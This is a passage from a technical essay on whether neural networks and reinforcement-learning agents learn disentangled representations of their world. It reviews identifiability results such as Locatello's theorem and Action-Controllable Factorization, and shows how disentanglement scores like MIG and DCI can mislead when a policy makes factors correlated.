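So far, the argument shows only that networks with matching outputs can have different internal representations. Two studies from 2025 examined the internal representations of trained networks whose outputs were nearly perfect. Neither tested a reinforcement learning policy, so their results apply to agents only by analogy.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position draws one image. We can also draw each hidden neuron's activity as an image to see how the network builds the picture.

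One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing favourites from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm altered and enlarged the networks that generated the images. To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved one into a standard layered form and replaced its weights with random ones. They then used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, to train it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the evolved network's image.

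They did this for a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and the copies looked the same as the originals. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and distinct neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained copy shows no such symmetry until its output layer. Single weights in the evolved networks changed one feature without altering the rest, such as the height of the skull's mouth or the angle of the apple's stem. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually distorted the picture or altered several features together, such as the apple's size and its stem.

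Kumar and colleagues call the copies' internal structure a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network handles one thing with several disconnected pieces, such as separate computations for the two halves of the skull. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce both defects.

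The (u, v) code is entangled but not fractured, because one rule for "right" covers the whole open grid. A fractured agent might have one rule for the top half of the grid and another for the bottom half. If "right" moved the agent half as far, it would have to correct both rules, even if each rule used x and y.

The study goes further than the re-encoding argument by showing that training can miss an orderly solution even when one is available. The evolved network's weights fit the copy's architecture exactly, but training produced a different solution.

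The copy might just be a rotated version of the original, as (u, v) is of (x, y). To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the skull copy's activity along the directions in which it varied most, which made it look only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, so the result didn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network still changed in meaningful ways, and the copy still produced distortions. Copies built with ReLU units, a more common kind of artificial neuron, were also disorderly.

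I wouldn't put too much weight on three pictures that people judged mainly by eye. Kumar and colleagues also selected which weight changes to display, although they published the complete set. The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause, because people guided the evolution of the originals. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce fixed Picbreeder images without human breeders. The algorithm produced larger networks than the originals, which fits their view that the fixed target is an important cause.

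Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is behavioural and therefore weaker. In three trials of each problem, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but always gave a wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The researchers acknowledge that this improvement doesn't show whether GPT-4 had one general procedure for counting or had learned to cover more cases.

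### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the positions of planets. It had 109 million parameters and learned from ten million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The inductive bias probe was developed to find out what the model had learned. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from limited data in one way rather than another. The method briefly fine-tunes the trained model on a small new task whose answers depend only on the true state, then checks how it generalizes to other inputs. An ordinary probe instead reads information from fixed activations.

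Their simplest test uses a row of positions, like a grid with one row. An agent starts at position 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on a few labelled sequences. If the model uses the agent's final position to predict the label, it should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place and often give different labels to sequences that end in different places.

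With five positions, the transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal. But on scales where 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network with memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures.

For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Across 100 small tasks, the transformer gave similar answers for some very different states and different answers for some very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict gravitational force, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none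 of them Newton's, and three contained only one mass and no distance. When they used a comparison model trained directly on the true state, they found the correct law every time.

Part of this failure may come from missing information. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so that mass is hard to infer from the planet's positions, even though the force depends on it. Predicting the path may therefore not have required the transformer to represent mass. Missing information doesn't explain why distance disappeared from three of the formulas, since distance can be calculated directly from the positions.

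Results from the board game Othello also suggest that models can keep enough information to predict legal moves while losing other details. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed the correct set of next moves.

A model with an entangled code could still pass the inductive bias probe. The probe checks only whether two inputs lead to the same state, and the answer is the same in the (x, y) and (u, v) codes. Failure therefore indicates that the model doesn't carry the state over to new tasks, which is a more basic problem than entanglement. Its activations may still contain the state in a form that a little further training fails to use.

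Architecture also made a difference here. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data.

### What capable agents must contain

A serious counterargument is that an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks should have learned how its environment works, because narrow tricks are unlikely to explain its success. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue many goals in a single environment.

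Their agent sees the full state and receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, its rules stay fixed, and every state is reachable from every other. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

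|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose "right" works nine times out of ten, so P is 0.9, and let δ be 0.1. The error in the recovered model is then at most 0.14 for goals with up to 11 subgoals, 0.045 for up to 101 and 0.014 for up to 1,001. The longer the goals the agent can pursue, the tighter this limit becomes.

The recovery method is to give the agent either-or goals and observe which option it pursues. For example, we could ask it to try "right" 100 times and succeed either at least k times or fewer than k times. A capable agent pursues the more likely option. As we raise k, its choice should switch at around 90, which reveals that "right" succeeds about 90% of the time.

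Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem and shows that it also holds for less general agents, because the proof requires only goals that combine two different subgoals.

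These theorems don't conflict with the earlier results. The orbit model predicted positions and pursued no goals. An agent can drop y if it has a single goal, but not if it must visit any squares in any order. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal due at the next step even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

A recoverable world model still needn't be disentangled. The recovery method uses only the agent's policy, and agents with the (x, y) and (u, v) codes have the same policy, so the method returns the same table for both. That table gives the probability of moving from one whole state to another, without dividing the state into x and y. Richens and colleagues stress that they recover the model from the policy, not from the activations, and that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example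 to plan.

No theorem whose conditions concern only what an agent achieves can establish disentanglement, because re-encoding the agent's representation doesn't change what it achieves. If one agent meets the conditions, so do all re-encoded versions of it, including those whose codes mix every factor with every other. Anything the theorem proves must be true of all these versions, so it can't prove that the factors are separated.

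The theorem about changing environments comes closer to a claim about factors, because a causal model describes how separate variables affect one another. Richens and colleagues describe a state with two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y. An agent can achieve every goal in this environment without learning the direction of influence, because almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with both directions. An agent that must adapt to changes in the environment has to learn the direction, but it could still store X and Y as their sum and difference, so that no single number in its representation corresponds to either variable.

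## Can an agent recover the true factors from its own experience?

Suppose we choose x and y as the grid's factors and want an agent to learn the (x, y) code from only its observations and a record of its actions. An identifiability result is a proof that, under stated assumptions, every representation that fits such data recovers the true factors, apart from their order and the scale of each one. The best-known theorem on the subject is negative, and the positive results all add assumptions to get around it.

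### Why independence is not enough

Let x and y be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A plot of many samples is a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

Both u and v have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal numbers with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are also independent standard normals. A learner that looks only for independent numbers therefore cannot distinguish the pair x and y from the pair u and v.

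This can also work when the cloud is not round. If x and y are uniform between 0 and 1, the cloud is a square, and rotating it directly gives a diamond whose coordinates are not independent. But we can convert each uniform number into a normal one, rotate the pair, and convert each result back into a uniform number. The two new numbers are independent and uniform, and each depends on both x and y. For example, with a 45-degree rotation, raising x from 0.5 to 0.84 while y stays at 0.5 moves both new numbers from 0.5 to 0.76.

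Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved the general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If z consists of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but each number in f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere. For each such f, we can adjust the process that generates the images so that f(z) yields the same distribution of images as z. A learner therefore cannot determine from the images alone which set of factors produced them, and a code that is disentangled for z is entangled for f(z).

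Locatello and colleagues proved this for independent factors and expect a similar result for dependent ones. They stress that learning the factors may still be possible in practice, but only with suitable assumptions about both the model and the data. Larger networks and more images do not remove the need for these assumptions, because the theorem holds even when the learner knows the exact distribution of images.

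They also trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six regularization strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder that encourage a disentangled code. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a run with poor settings and a good seed often beat one with good settings and a bad seed.

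The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. In one test, they chose the settings that had scored best with one seed and compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. The chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the images and the score stayed the same, but in only 54.9%, little better than chance, when both were drawn at random. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and reached the same conclusions.

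The experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they tested methods from 2017 and 2018 on still images with no actions, and they don't show how later methods perform. The theorem still holds, so any method that recovers the factors must rely on something the theorem leaves out.

### What can break the tie

An agent's experience contains more than a collection of images, and each of the following provides information that can distinguish x and y from u and v.

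The agent knows which action it took, so a learner can look for the code in which each action changes as few numbers as possible. This favours x and y only if each action moves the agent along one of those axes, which is not the case for the robot that circles a post.

Dependencies can also be sparse, as those of x and y are at the grid's edges. There, u and v each depend on both. Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity (DMS), which Lachapelle and colleagues introduced in 2022, penalizes unnecessary dependencies and unnecessary action effects.

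Changes over time help even if nobody records the actions. Suppose the agent spends part of its time in a hall, where x and y both have variance 1, and part in a corridor, where x has variance 4 and y still has variance 1. Then u and v are uncorrelated in the hall but have a correlation of 0.6 in the corridor. If the learner knows which place each image came from and requires independence in both, (u, v) fails. Among codes made of weighted sums, only x and y pass, up to order and scale. If the two variances always changed in proportion, (u, v) would pass too, and the learner could not tell which code was the true one.

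Training on several tasks can also help, but only with a penalty on how much of the code each task's network uses. Suppose one task requires x and another requires y. If each network can take weighted sums of the whole code without penalty, both tasks are as easy with (u, v) as with (x, y), so training on both ensures only that the code contains the information. A penalty for each number used favors (x, y), because the two networks use two numbers in total with that code and four with (u, v).

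### Comparing each action with doing nothing

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026), in *From Pixels to Factors*, developed the idea of sparse actions into a method called Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF). Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and one for colour. The lamp occasionally flickers or changes colour by itself. To find out what the power switch does, we can compare what happens when we flip it and when we touch nothing. The colour behaves the same way in both cases, so any difference is due to power.

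The method assumes that the agent has a do-nothing action, a₀. When it takes another action a, the factors that a affects change according to a, and all the others change as they would have under a₀. For an observation o and the next observation o′, ACF uses the ratio

rₐ = P(o′ | o, a) / P(o′ | o, a₀)

To see what this ratio isolates, suppose the action "right" moves the agent one square to the right nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves it in place. If the agent does nothing, wind moves it one square to the right one time in ten. The background changes colour one time in five, whatever the agent does.

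| Outcome | Probability after "right" | Probability after doing nothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square right, same colour | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 9 |
| One square right, new colour | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 9 |
| Same square, same colour | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1/9 |
| Same square, new colour | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 1/9 |

The colour's probability appears in both columns and cancels, so the ratio depends only on where the agent ends up. With continuous images, both densities also contain a factor for how drawing the image stretches the space of states, and this cancels too. An agent can therefore estimate the ratio from images without knowing the factors. The division requires that doing nothing sometimes leads to the same outcome. Without the wind, the ratio for a move to the right would be infinite.

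ACF's encoder turns an image into a code z with K numbers. For each number, a small network called an energy function, Eᵢ, scores how plausible its next value zᵢ′ is, given the action and the whole current code. The scores add up to a prediction of the next code:

P(z′ | z, a) ∝ exp( E₁(z₁′, a, z) + … + E_K(z_K′, a, z) )

The logarithm of the ratio is then the sum of the differences Eᵢ(zᵢ′, a, z) − Eᵢ(zᵢ′, a₀, z), apart from a normalizing constant. If the action "right" affects only x and one number stores x, only that number's difference should vary with the next code.

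The encoder and the energy functions learn together from recorded transitions, with a weighted sum of four losses:

- The forward loss rewards the model for picking the true next code out of a batch of codes from other transitions.
- The inverse loss rewards it for inferring the action from the codes before and after.
- The ratio loss trains a classifier for each action except doing nothing. The classifier uses the log ratio to distinguish that action's transitions from those of other actions.
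- The policy loss fits a model of how often the policy that collected the data chose each action, so that the classifiers can correct for it.

ACF does not reconstruct images. Its forward and inverse losses make the code keep the information needed to predict the effects of actions, but Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues point out that these losses do not align the code with the factors, since a rotated code can fit equally well. The ratio loss is meant to produce that alignment.

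### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that the encoder is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, and adds four conditions.

1. **Complete observations.** The set of possible states is connected, and the function that turns a state into an observation is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
2. **Noticeable effects.** At least one action affects each factor. When an action affects a factor, the ratio between that factor's probability under the action and under doing nothing varies with the factor's next value.
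3. **Accurate energies.** Each energy function matches the logarithm of the transition probability for its own number.
4. **Sparse effects in the code.** For each action, the difference between its energy and the do-nothing energy varies with the next value of at most one number.

If all of this holds, each number in the code is a smooth, invertible function of one factor, and each factor has its own number.

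The proof compares how the log ratio varies in the true factors with how it varies in the code. If an action affects only x, the log ratio varies only with x′ in the true factors and, by the sparsity condition, with only one number in the code, say z₃′. A change in y′ leaves the ratio unchanged, so it must leave z₃′ unchanged too, and z₃ therefore depends on x alone. Repeating this argument with an action for each factor matches every factor to its own number. Because the set of states is connected, z₃ can't follow x in one region and y in another.

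The result depends heavily on the sparsity condition, which concerns what the model has learned, not the environment. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that the ratio loss produces this sparsity. They reason that the classifiers compete, because each has to distinguish its action from all the others, which would be harder if two classifiers relied on the same number.

A simple case shows that the losses do not always produce sparsity. Suppose an agent moves on an open plane, "right" adds 1 to x, and every step adds independent normal noise with variance σ² to both coordinates. The log ratio for "right" is

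(x′ − x − ½)/σ²

In the rotated code, x′ equals (u′ + v′)/√2, so the same expression splits into a term for u′ and a term for v′, which separate energies for u and v can represent exactly. Each of the four losses therefore reaches the same minimum for both codes, although only (x, y) meets the sparsity condition.

On a grid with uncertain moves, the energy functions themselves favour x and y over the rotated code, u and v. When "right" sometimes fails, u and v either both increase or both stay the same. No sum of separate scores for u and v can represent this, so the rotated code predicts less well. Whether ACF's losses can distinguish two codes therefore depends on the randomness in the environment.

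### Results on Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested ACF on 32 × 32 pixel images from four small environments. In Grid2D, the agent moves in four directions on an open plane. In FourRooms, it also has an orientation. In Taxi, it drives a passenger to a destination, and in DoorKey it needs a key to open a door. Each run used 150,000 transitions, collected to cover the states and actions. The baselines were DMS, generalized contrastive learning (GCL) and Markov state abstractions, which uses forward and inverse predictions but does not aim for disentanglement.

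In the table, the score before the slash measures how well each factor can be predicted from its own number in the code, averaged over factors (1 is perfect). The score after the slash is the largest leak, meaning the most that any number in the code predicts a factor belonging to a different number (0 is perfect). Both scores are averaged over five runs and corrected for correlations between the factors.

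| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 / 0.000 | 0.792 / 0.014 | 0.635 / 0.348 | 0.494 / 0.709 |
| GCL | 0.982 / 0.002 | 0.151 / 0.083 | 0.532 / 0.526 | 0.402 / 0.457 |
| DMS | 0.632 / 0.072 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.215 / 0.221 | 0.220 / 0.517 |
| Markov | 0.521 / 0.874 | 0.081 / 0.061 | 0.281 / 0.313 | 0.128 / 0.310 |

ACF's code matches the true factors best in all four environments. Its advantage is clearest in FourRooms, where moving forward changes the column if the agent faces east and the row if it faces north. ACF lets an action's effect depend on the state, while DMS assumes one fixed pattern of dependencies and had difficulty converging. In Taxi, planners whose world models used ACF's code earned more reward than planners whose models used any baseline's code, but less than those whose models used variables chosen by an expert.

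The claim that ACF "recovers" the controllable factors is too strong for Taxi and DoorKey. In DoorKey, ACF's match is about half of a perfect score, and its largest leak is the worst among the four methods. Part of the low match is expected, because the comparison includes the door's position, which no action can change. The 2025 preprint of the same work reports that ACF did not identify the door's vertical coordinate.

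An ablation on DoorKey also raises doubts about how much the ratio loss contributes. Removing it lowered the average match from 0.57 to 0.51, which is within the variation between runs, while removing the forward loss lowered it to 0.20. A version that kept the separate energies but used only ordinary forward and inverse losses reached 0.49, compared with an uncorrected 0.16 for the Markov baseline. Scoring each number separately may therefore matter more than the comparison with doing nothing, at least in this environment.

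### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes a connected, continuous state space. Of the four environments, only Grid2D has a continuous state, and the others have discrete squares. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore applies only to Grid2D, where ACF and GCL were both almost perfect. In Taxi, even the true factors break the sparsity condition that each action affects one number, because a move with the passenger aboard changes both the taxi's position and the passenger's. ACF still did better than the baselines in Taxi, but the proof doesn't explain why.

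The condition on observations excludes many realistic cases. If a box hides the key, two states with the key in different places can produce the same image, so no encoder can recover the difference from that image. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues leave partial observability, occlusion and irrelevant visual variation to future work.

The theorem also doesn't cover factors that no action changes. For a driving agent, these include the weather and perhaps the layout of the roads, which matter for its decisions. Delayed effects aren't covered either, because the ratio compares only the next observation. If a button opens a door five seconds later, pressing it and doing nothing lead to the same next image.

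The comparison also needs enough examples of doing nothing. A related proposal for world models, *IADD-TR* (2026), describes each transition in two steps, in which the action first produces an intermediate state and the environment then changes on its own. It uses a zero action as the reference for that intermediate state, and extends the match to other actions only where zero-action data cover the relevant states. This requirement may be a serious restriction in practice, because a drone or a car at speed cannot safely do nothing, and an agent trained for reward will rarely choose to.

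### Other routes and their assumptions

Some identifiability results apply to blocks of factors rather than single factors. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same four-way division by control and reward as *CausalDreamer*. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues describe this approach as identifiable but note that it does not encourage disentanglement within each block.

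*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they affect the observation, without using actions or statistics. In the strictest version, each pixel depends on at most one factor, and no factor can be split into parts that affect separate pixels. If a learned model generates images from the same number of parts, and no two parts affect the same pixel, then each part must correspond to one true factor.

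In the work of Matthes and colleagues, correlated factors can still be recovered, provided every combination of their values remains possible. An agent's column and row, for example, are correlated if it mostly walks along a diagonal. But the factors in this work are usually whole objects. An agent's column and row affect many of the same pixels, so its position counts as a single factor under the strict criterion.

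Shadows, reflections, transparency and partly hidden objects all violate the strict version, which allows only one factor to affect each pixel. Weaker versions allow some overlap. One requires only that no factor's set of pixels contains another's, which fails if an object is visible only in a mirror. Another requires the true division to have fewer links between factors and pixels than any division that mixes factors. If each object has a single factor, this can fail only when more than half of the affected pixels are shared.

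Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, consider a network that predicts the outcomes of experiments on a physical object. The network may use a different part of its code for each experiment, which they also call an action or task. They prove that if the network uses as few of the code's numbers as possible for every experiment, the numbers shared by any group of experiments depend only on the factors those experiments share.

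For example, suppose an object's weight depends only on its mass m, and the force on it in an electric field depends only on its charge q. If the two can be measured separately, the code must separate m and q. The code (m, m + q) fails because predicting the force would take both of its numbers, when one is enough. But if the force can be measured only together with the weight, (m, m + q) needs no more numbers than (m, q), and the theorem guarantees only that m is recovered. Similarly, an agent with one task that needs x and another that needs both x and y could learn x and x + y.

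Muñoz-Gil and colleagues built a variational autoencoder in which one encoder computes the code from the observation and another selects, for each experiment, which numbers in the code to obscure with noise. In a test with four factors, one experiment depended on the first two and the other on the last three. One number in the learned code followed only the shared second factor, as the theorem predicts. Two of the other numbers mixed factors.

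A simulated physics test shows how much the learned factors depend on the available experiments. The network had to predict an object's path after a collision, which depends on its mass, and its path in an electric field, which depends only on the ratio of its charge to its mass. It therefore learned mass and this ratio rather than mass and charge. When the researchers added a strong magnetic field that affected both experiments, each of the two numbers the network learned mixed mass and charge.

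The framework doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because its experiments don't change mass and charge, whereas an agent's actions change the state it is trying to represent. The result is more relevant to an agent with many goals in one environment, since goals, like experiments, can depend on different factors. But it relies on each task using as little of the representation as possible. Training a standard network on many tasks doesn't ensure this, and if every task needs every factor, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them will be separated.

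### Why a proof does not certify a trained network

An identifiability theorem applies only to models that meet its conditions, and training may not produce such a model. Matthes and colleagues provide direct evidence of this. They couldn't optimize their weaker criterion directly, so they trained autoencoders with a practical substitute, using artificial data in which the parts of the observation affected by different factors overlapped to varying degrees. The substitute worked reliably when there was little overlap, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

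The DMS baseline failed for a different reason. It also has an identifiability proof, but its match in FourRooms was 0.000. The proof is valid but assumes a fixed pattern of dependencies, and that assumption doesn't hold for an agent that turns around.

Even a successful run meets the conditions only approximately. ACF's theorem requires an action's energy difference to depend on only one number and not at all on the others. If the code is the true one rotated by five degrees, an action that affects only x still changes a second number by about 9% as much as the first. The theorem does not cover this case and does not limit how much mixing a small violation can cause.

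An engineer can check some of the conditions without a list of factors. Computing how each energy difference in a trained ACF model varies with each number in the next code tests sparsity directly. Prediction errors on new transitions give some evidence of how accurate the energies are. But no one can tell from the images alone whether they reveal the whole state, because two states that look identical count as one in the data. For example, an agent that has never seen inside the box can't learn from its images that its code omits the key's position.

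## What do disentanglement scores measure, and when do they mislead?

When a simulator supplies the true factors, researchers can measure how well a trained network's code matches them. They record the value of every factor and every unit (one number in the code) in many states, then summarize the match as a score, usually from 0 to 1. The standard scores are based on different definitions of a good match, and all of them depend on which states are included. In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy usually determines those states, so a change of policy can reverse the ranking of two codes even if neither code has changed.

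### The standard scores

The definitions here follow Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDLAM*, and Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. The simplest score is probe accuracy. For a numerical factor, researchers often fit a linear probe to the whole code and compute, on states they kept out of the fitting,

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the factor)

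A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. The score measures informativeness but not how the code arranges the information.

The mutual information gap (MIG) does consider the arrangement. The mutual information I(z; f) is the number of bits by which knowing unit z reduces uncertainty about factor f, and the entropy H(f) is the uncertainty beforehand. For each factor, the gap compares the two units that carry the most information about it:

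MIG_f = ( I(best unit; f) − I(second-best unit; f) ) / H(f)

The overall score is the average over factors.

Modularity goes unit by unit instead. Let m_ik be the information that unit i carries about factor k, let m_i* be the largest of these values, and let K be the number of factors. Then

Mod_i = 1 − ( sum of m_ik² over all factors except the best ) / ( (K − 1) m_i*² )

and the overall score is the average over units. A unit scores 1 if it carries information about one factor only, and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them.

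The DCI score has three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Researchers train one probe per factor on the whole code and record how important each unit is to each probe. With a linear probe, the importance R_ij of unit i for factor j can be the absolute size of its weight. For d factors and m units,

D_i = 1 − H(unit i's importances across factors) / log d

C_j = 1 − H(factor j's importances across units) / log m

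H is the entropy of the importances after rescaling them to add up to 1. It is 0 if one entry has all the importance, and reaches its maximum if all entries have an equal share. Disentanglement is the average of D_i over units, and completeness is the average of C_j over factors, both weighted by total importance. Informativeness is the probes' average accuracy, for example their R².

Suppose a grid has two columns and two rows, so that x and y are each 0 or 1, and all four squares appear equally often in the data. Each factor then has 1 bit of entropy. In the (x, y) code, the first unit carries 1 bit about x and the second carries none, so the gap is 1. In the (u, v) code, u = x + y reveals x when u is 0 or 2, which is half the time, and gives no information about x when u is 1, so u carries 0.5 bit about x. v = x − y also carries 0.5 bit, so the gap is 0, although a linear probe still recovers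 x exactly as (u + v)/2.

The table adds two more codes. One stores x twice, and the other stores x next to a unit that is always 0.

| Score | (x, y) | (u, v) | (x, x, y) | (x, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average R² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information gap | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |

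(For the third code, the completeness value assumes that the probe divides the importance equally between the two copies of x.)

Storing a factor in two units lowers the mutual information gap and completeness, which are computed for each factor, but not modularity or disentanglement, which are computed for each unit. The first two scores can therefore be low for codes that need several units per factor. For example, on a wrapping grid with four columns, the code from the linear symmetry definition stores the column as a cosine and a sine. Each carries 1.5 of the column's 2 bits, so the gap is 0, even though the code is disentangled under that definition.

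### A better policy can lower the score

Suppose x is 1 when a traffic light is green and y is 1 when the car is moving. An untrained policy drives and stops at random, so all four combinations of x and y are equally common. A fully trained policy moves when the light is green and stops when it isn't, so x always equals y. Both policies use the same encoder, which has one unit for the light and one for the motion.

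On the trained policy's data, the motion unit also carries 1 bit about the light. Both units in the (x, y) code are now equally informative about each factor, so the code's gap falls from 1 to 0. In the (u, v) code, u is always 0 or 2 and determines both factors, while v is always 0 and carries no information. This code's gap rises from 0 to 1, so the ranking of the two codes reverses.

The reversal can also happen with an imperfect policy. Suppose red and green are equally common and x equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2. Then u carries p bits about each factor and v carries 1 − p, so the gap of (u, v) is 2p − 1. The gap of (x, y) is the remaining uncertainty about x given y, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

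| Share of time with x = y | Gap of (x, y) | Gap of (u, v) | Modularity of (x, y) | Modularity of (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 0.5 |

The two gaps cross at about 83%. Modularity behaves differently because u is equally informative about x and y at every value of p, so it always scores 0. The (x, y) code scores higher until the correlation is perfect, when each of its units reveals both factors. At that point v carries no information, and if we leave it out, (u, v) also scores 0. The formula printed by Yang and colleagues adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, so v scores 1, as if it were perfectly modular. This alone puts (u, v) ahead, with an average of 0.5.

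The DCI score also becomes unstable when x always equals y. The two units of the (x, y) code are then identical, so a probe can divide the importance between them in any way, and disentanglement can be anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the division. For (u, v), all the importance falls on u, which gives a disentanglement of 0 and a completeness of 1.

Even probe accuracy is misleading on these data. A code that stores only the light gets a perfect R² for motion, because the light predicts the motion. A probe fitted to (u, v) can learn the rule x = u/2, which is correct until the car moves on red. Then u is 1, and the probe predicts x = 0.5, halfway between red and green.

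*Learning Disentangled Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Self-Supervised Learning* (Raman, 2025) gives this dependence on the policy as one reason the traditional scores are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. An agent's past actions make the factors correlated, and the data shift towards a few high-reward states as the policy improves. If an early and a late version of an agent are each scored on their own data, a difference between the scores can therefore reflect changes in the encoder, the data, or both. The same problem affects comparisons between two agents with different policies.

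Raman proposes reporting the gap together with the Frobenius norm of the units' correlation matrix, which can be computed without a list of factors. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations, and lower values mean less correlated units. But on balanced data (x, y) and (u, v) tie at 1.41, because u and v are uncorrelated too. When x equals y 90% of the time, (x, y) rises to 1.81 and (u, v) stays at 1.41, so the entangled code does better on this score too.

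### Correlated factors also change what a network learns

So far the codes have been fixed, but in practice the encoder usually learns from the same correlated data, which can cause it to learn an entangled code.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, using 4,260 models trained on still images. In one version of 3D Shapes, they made an object's size rise and fall with the viewing angle. They then examined the model with the best DCI score among the 180 trained on the most strongly correlated version. Two of its units were close to u and v, with one following the direction in which size and angle rise together and the other following the smaller differences between them.

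Träuble and colleagues measured the mixing with a pairwise entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to tell apart using the units that encode them. The score averaged 0.38 for size and angle, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. When size and angle were not correlated, they scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller on the other two image sets (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16). Träuble and colleagues also found that standard scores computed over all factors did not reveal the mixing.

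They also prove that when the true factors are correlated, a generative model that assumes independent code numbers can match the data perfectly only with an entangled code. An agent's encoder could therefore learn a code like (u, v) from correlated experience, and that code would have a high mutual information gap when measured on the same experience.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) has a related weakness. It pairs each factor with a different unit to maximize the average absolute correlation. On balanced data, the (x, y) code scores 1 and the (u, v) code scores 0.71. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

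A third code stores x + 0.5y and 0.5x + y. It scores 0.89 on balanced data and 0.98 when x equals y 90% of the time, although the mixing is the same in both cases. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, correlation raised the scores of entangled codes to as high as 0.97. They built these codes from formulas instead of training networks, so the failures come from the score, not from unsuccessful training.

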